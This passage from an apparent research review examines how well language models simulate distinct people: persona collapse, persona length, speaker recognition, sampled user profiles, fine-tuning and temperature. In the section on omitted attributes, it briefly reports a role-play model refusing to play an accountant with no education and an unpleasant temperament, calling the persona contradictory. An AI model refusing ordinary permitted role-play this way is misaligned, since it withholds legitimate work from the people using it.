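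Another measure of distinctness is how much more similar a persona's conversations are to one another than to other personas' conversations. In tests by Konnelly and colleagues, GPT-5-mini's conversations as an anxious customer had an average similarity of 0.65 to one another and 0.48 to its conversations as other customers, a difference of 0.17.

### Persona collapse

In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a large set of prompted personas varies as much as a large group of people. They call it *persona collapse* when a model is given many different personas but its behaviour falls into a few clusters.

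The personas were built by combining 26 attributes at random, including age, country, hobbies and personality. Removing impossible combinations, such as a five-year-old accountant, left 1,144 personas. Eight instruction-tuned models, most of them open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, played these personas. Each persona filled in a 44-question personality test, judged 131 moral dilemmas and introduced itself three times.

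For the personality test, the researchers had answers from 2,058 Americans. They treated each set of 44 answers as a point in space and used three measures:

- *Coverage* is the share of real people who have at least one simulated person nearby.
- The *Hopkins statistic* is about 0.5 if the points are scattered at random and approaches 1 if they form clumps.
- *Local intrinsic dimensionality* estimates how many independent ways the points vary.

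The last column of the table gives the average ICC for seven features of wording in the self-introductions.

| | Coverage | Hopkins statistic | Dimensionality | ICC of introductions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | Not measured |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 | 0.33 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 0.28 |
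| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 0.17 |

CoSER-Llama-8B, a role-play model, collapsed the most, choosing the middle option for 83.7% of its answers. MiniMax-M2-Her, another role-play model, was the most varied, but few real people answered as it did. Its introductions also differed almost as much between runs of the same persona as between different personas, so it resembles simulator A.

Qwen3-4B was closer to simulator B. Its personas differed more consistently but followed a fixed template, and 13.6% of the introductions checked began with the same sentence frame.

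Adding personas hardly helped. As the researchers increased the number from 50 to 1,100, the simulated groups gained little coverage or dimensionality.

Some of the mismatch may come from the personas, which randomly combine attributes from several countries and so do not reproduce the American population. But when Qwen3-32B received profiles of the same 2,058 Americans, its answers still formed separate clusters.

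Models can also exaggerate the differences that a prompt mentions. For Qwen3-32B, personas described as high and low in a personality trait differed by an average Cohen's $d$ of 13.7. That is more than three times the difference between the top and bottom thirds of real people, which is about 4.1 if their scores follow a normal curve. Xiao and colleagues compare the 13.7 with typical differences between groups of people, 0.1 to 0.5, but this is unfair because the prompts assigned the trait itself.

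*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) found a similar excess when it compared simulated answers with those of matched people. The attributes in the persona predicted 19% of the variation in the real answers, but 70% in Gemini's and 73% in GPT-5-mini's. Simulated people who fit the same description were therefore too much alike.

Models also leave out some of the attributes they are given. On average, 89% of the self-introductions mentioned the persona's gender and 86% its country, but only 30% mentioned age and 23% social class. One role-play model refused to play an accountant with no education, high neuroticism and low agreeableness, on the grounds that the combination was contradictory.

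Xiao and colleagues tested no base models and none of the leading proprietary assistants, so their results do not show how much of the collapse comes from assistant training.

### Do longer descriptions help?

In *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025) compared long persona descriptions with short ones. They took 100 personas from PersonaHub, a large collection of invented personas, and shortened each to its first clause. For example, a PR manager with expertise in press releases for influencers became "a PR manager". Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3 then answered 100 creative-writing requests as each persona and with no persona.

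The researchers measured repetition by how much a program could compress the answers, since repetitive text compresses more. They also measured how similar the answers were in meaning. The figures below come from tests in which the prompt limited each answer to about the length of a human answer. Lower values mean more variety.

| Persona | Llama: compression, similarity | DeepSeek: compression, similarity |
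|---|---|---|
| None | 2.57, 0.55 | 2.29, 0.54 |
| Short | 2.51, 0.55 | 2.24, 0.55 |
| Long | 2.51, 0.55 | 2.20, 0.55 |

The human answers scored 2.51 for compression and 0.53 for similarity. Personas made the wording slightly less repetitive, but long descriptions worked almost no better than short ones. Limiting answer length without a persona improved Llama's compression score from 2.77 to 2.57, while adding a persona without a length limit improved it only to 2.71.

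These scores are a poor measure of differences between people, because each set contained one answer to each of 100 different requests, so much of the variety came from the requests. In a separate check, DeepSeek's answers to the same request with short and long personas had an average similarity of 0.79. More detailed requests tended to produce more similar answers, which suggests that a persona affects answers less when the task is specific.

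A longer description can still make the simulated differences between people more accurate. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) tested this with survey answers instead of dialogue, subtracting the average human answer to each question to leave only how far each person departed from it. With no information about the person, GPT-4.1's predictions explained 0.10% of the variation in these departures. Demographics raised this to 2.19%, and a full record of the person's earlier surveys to 4.44%.

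When the researchers matched each person's predictions to someone else, the 4.44% fell to at most 0.036%. The model had therefore learned something about the individuals, but very little. Predicting the average answer for everyone was still slightly more accurate than using GPT-4.1 with the full records (76.9 versus 75.8 out of 100).

Inconsistency in people's answers doesn't explain the poor predictions. In a related dataset, participants answered the same questions about four weeks apart, and 61.2% of the variation in their departures from the average was stable.

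A review of 21 simulation studies, *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025), also found no reliable benefit from more detailed personas. Nine of the studies measured variance, and only two of those found as much variance among simulated people as among real people. Neither of those two was the study with the most detailed personas.

### Can a judge recognise the intended speaker?

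If simulated people differ in the right way, a judge should be able to match their words to their descriptions. *When Harry Meets Superman* (Occhipinti, Guerini and Nissim, 2025) tested this with film characters and with ordinary people invented by a language model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote eight-turn dialogues between pairs of them based on short biographies, both with prompting alone and after fine-tuning on film dialogue.

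A judge model then tried to pick the speaker's biography from three, so a random guess would be right 33% of the time. The two wrong biographies were the available ones most similar to the correct one. The researchers also varied what the judge knew about the other person in the conversation.

| What the judge saw of the partner | Original film dialogue | Prompted model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
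| Biography and words | 82.0% | 75.5% | 59.4% |
| Biography only | 80.5% | 75.1% | 59.4% |
| Words only | 58.8% | 74.2% | 51.7% |
| Neither | 57.7% | 73.5% | 51.5% |

Knowing the partner's biography helped the judge, especially with the original dialogue. Occhipinti and colleagues infer that the models tailor a character's lines to the partner. That is plausible, but a biography could also help by revealing which film the pair came from.

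Unfamiliar partners made speakers harder to recognise. The judge recognised the fine-tuned model's speakers 70.3% of the time when characters talked to someone from their own film or two invented people talked to each other, but 49.6% of the time when characters talked to an invented person or someone from another film. The prompted model's recognition rate fell from 81.6% to 69.6%. Unfamiliar topics made almost no difference.

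The prompted model's speakers were easier to recognise because the model copied words from their biographies. About 41% of the rare words in the biographies turned up in its dialogues, compared with 5% for the fine-tuned model and 6% for the original films. For example, a simulated glider pilot who keeps saying "glider" is easy to identify but not lifelike. Fine-tuning removed most of this copying, so the drop in recognition doesn't show that fine-tuning made the characters more alike.

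Human judges found the task much harder. Across the original and fine-tuned dialogues combined, they chose correctly 50.9% of the time when they had full information about the partner and 35.1% of the time, close to chance, when they had none. They often felt that several biographies fit.

### Sampling behaviour from real users

A persona usually describes who someone is, but people also differ in what they do in conversation, such as whether they greet a chatbot or paste in code. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, compared 24 simulators with real chatbot users. A model described each user's behaviour, and a program sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters. The researchers then used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare how often real and simulated users fell into each cluster.

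In coding conversations, two sets of real users diverged from each other by 0.028, while the best simulator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, diverged from real users by 0.246. Its messages were often too friendly and grateful, and lacked the terse, commanding style of many real users. Many simulators also behaved alike, so switching models may not add much variety. Mixing conversations from Gemini and GPT-5.4 reduced the divergence from real users to 0.226.

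Triaridis, Sharp and Jojic (2026), in *Mine, Sample, Render*, sample behaviour directly from records of real users.

1. A model compares 600 real coding conversations and lists the ways in which users differ. The shorter of two lists has 84 attributes, such as asking with a direct command.
2. The model marks which attributes each real user shows.
3. A program draws attributes one at a time, taking account of how often they occur together. It can therefore produce new combinations without making them implausible.
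4. The prompt gives the simulator this profile and, where available, a quotation of up to 140 characters from a real user for each attribute. It tells the simulator to imitate the behaviour and not to copy the words.

The researchers compared this with a prompt that stated only the user's goal and with one that added a PersonaHub persona suited to coding. Each cell gives the divergence from real users, then the share of real clusters that contained at least one simulated user.

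| Simulator | Goal only | With persona | With sampled profile (84 attributes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.59, 46% | 0.62, 40% | 0.53, 56% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.52, 63% | 0.54, 59% | 0.31, 78% |
| GPT-4o | 0.64, 30% | 0.65, 26% | 0.37, 73% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.61, 40% | 0.62, 36% | 0.33, 78% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.61, 39% | 0.61, 42% | 0.30, 78% |

Ordinary personas reduced coverage for four of the five models, while sampled profiles increased it for all five. For GPT-4o, sampled profiles covered almost three times as many kinds of behaviour as ordinary personas.

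The experiment did not test profiles without quotations, so it cannot show how much the real users' words contributed. The quotations in one profile can also come from different people, which makes each simulated user a composite. The researchers did not run the same profile repeatedly to see whether it behaved consistently. Simulator A could do well on their measure because it counts each conversation once, regardless of which user was being simulated.

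### What fine-tuning does to each kind of variety

Training a separate adapter for each person should keep the simulated people distinct, because each adapter learns from different messages. Merrill and Srivastava found that fine-tuning made it easier to attribute simulated officials' statements to the right speaker, but Lee and colleagues found that training on one person's chats mainly changed style.

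*Beyond Borrowed Histories* trained a separate adapter for each of five volunteers, who had each written about 1,000 messages to role-playing chatbots. A judge model compared the adapters' messages with the volunteers' older ones and rated their similarity at 77.6 out of 100, compared with 61.7 for a model prompted with a written profile of the volunteer. The adapters ran on a Qwen model and the prompted simulator on a DeepSeek model, so the difference in models may explain part of the gap. The study did not report how well one volunteer's adapter matched another volunteer, which would have directly tested whether the simulated volunteers stayed different from one another.

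An adapter may also make each simulated person's speech less varied. Repeated training on a small archive can make Marta's favourite phrases too probable, so the simulated Marta complains about blight in every thread. This risk is plausible, but none of these studies measured it.

A single model trained on everyone's messages, with nothing to identify the speakers, learns a mixture of them, like the base models in Kang and colleagues' account. If well trained, it imitates a different user on each run rather than the average user. If it plays both Marta and Jo without information about either, it draws both from the same mixture, as in simulator A. Giving it each person's history can help it distinguish them, provided it learns to use the history.

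Ahn and colleagues' survey data show that a model's predictions can vary more while capturing the differences between people less accurately. In one dataset, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on many participants' answers increased the spread of its predictions from 63% to 93% of the human spread. But the share of variation it explained by predicting how each person reacts to particular questions fell from 4.31% to 1.71%. In a second dataset, with GPT-4.1-mini, that share fell from 5.67% to 0.52%. The predicted averages also became less accurate, especially in the first dataset, so part of the loss may reflect generally poor training. Researchers have not made the same measurement for dialogue.

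Role-play training reduced variety between personas in both of Xiao and colleagues' direct comparisons. Coverage fell from 0.47 to 0.16 when training turned Llama-3.1-8B into CoSER-Llama-8B, and from 0.64 to 0.56 in a similar step for Qwen3-32B. The ICC of the self-introductions fell from 0.33 to 0.28 for Llama and from 0.34 to 0.23 for Qwen, so a larger share of the variation came from repeated runs of the same persona. These models were trained to play characters rather than to imitate a particular real speaker, so the result may not apply to personal adapters.

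### What a higher temperature can repair

The *temperature* setting controls how random a model's choices are. At temperature $T$, an option with original probability $p_i$ gets the probability

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 makes unlikely options more likely but keeps the ranking of options by probability the same. Temperature applies to each token, but its effect is easier to see if we treat a whole reply as one choice between complaining about slugs and offering advice. The table gives the probability of a complaint.

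| Marta and Jo at $T = 1$ | Marta and Jo at $T = 2$ | Effect on the difference between them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.90 | 0.75 and 0.75 | Still none |
| 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.75 and 0.25 | Smaller |
| 0.999 and 0.90 | 0.97 and 0.75 | Larger |

Raising the temperature can therefore make each simulated person's answers more varied, and it can reveal differences between people that were hidden because the model nearly always chose the same answer. If the model gives two people identical answer probabilities, those probabilities will still match at a higher temperature. Raising the temperature can also make an already clear difference harder to see.

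Raising the temperature has had mixed results in experiments on human decisions and judgments. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), it spread out a model's clustered answers and brought their distribution closer to that of people's answers in a laboratory experiment. But in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), a model's answers hardly changed between temperatures of 0 and 2. According to the paper, sampling keeps returning the same answer if nearly all the probability is on it.

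More randomness can also break the links between one simulated person's answers. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) compared how strongly scores on different questionnaires correlated among real and simulated people. Raising the temperature above the default moved all three models further from the human correlations, probably because random changes to each answer do not preserve the connections between a person's traits.
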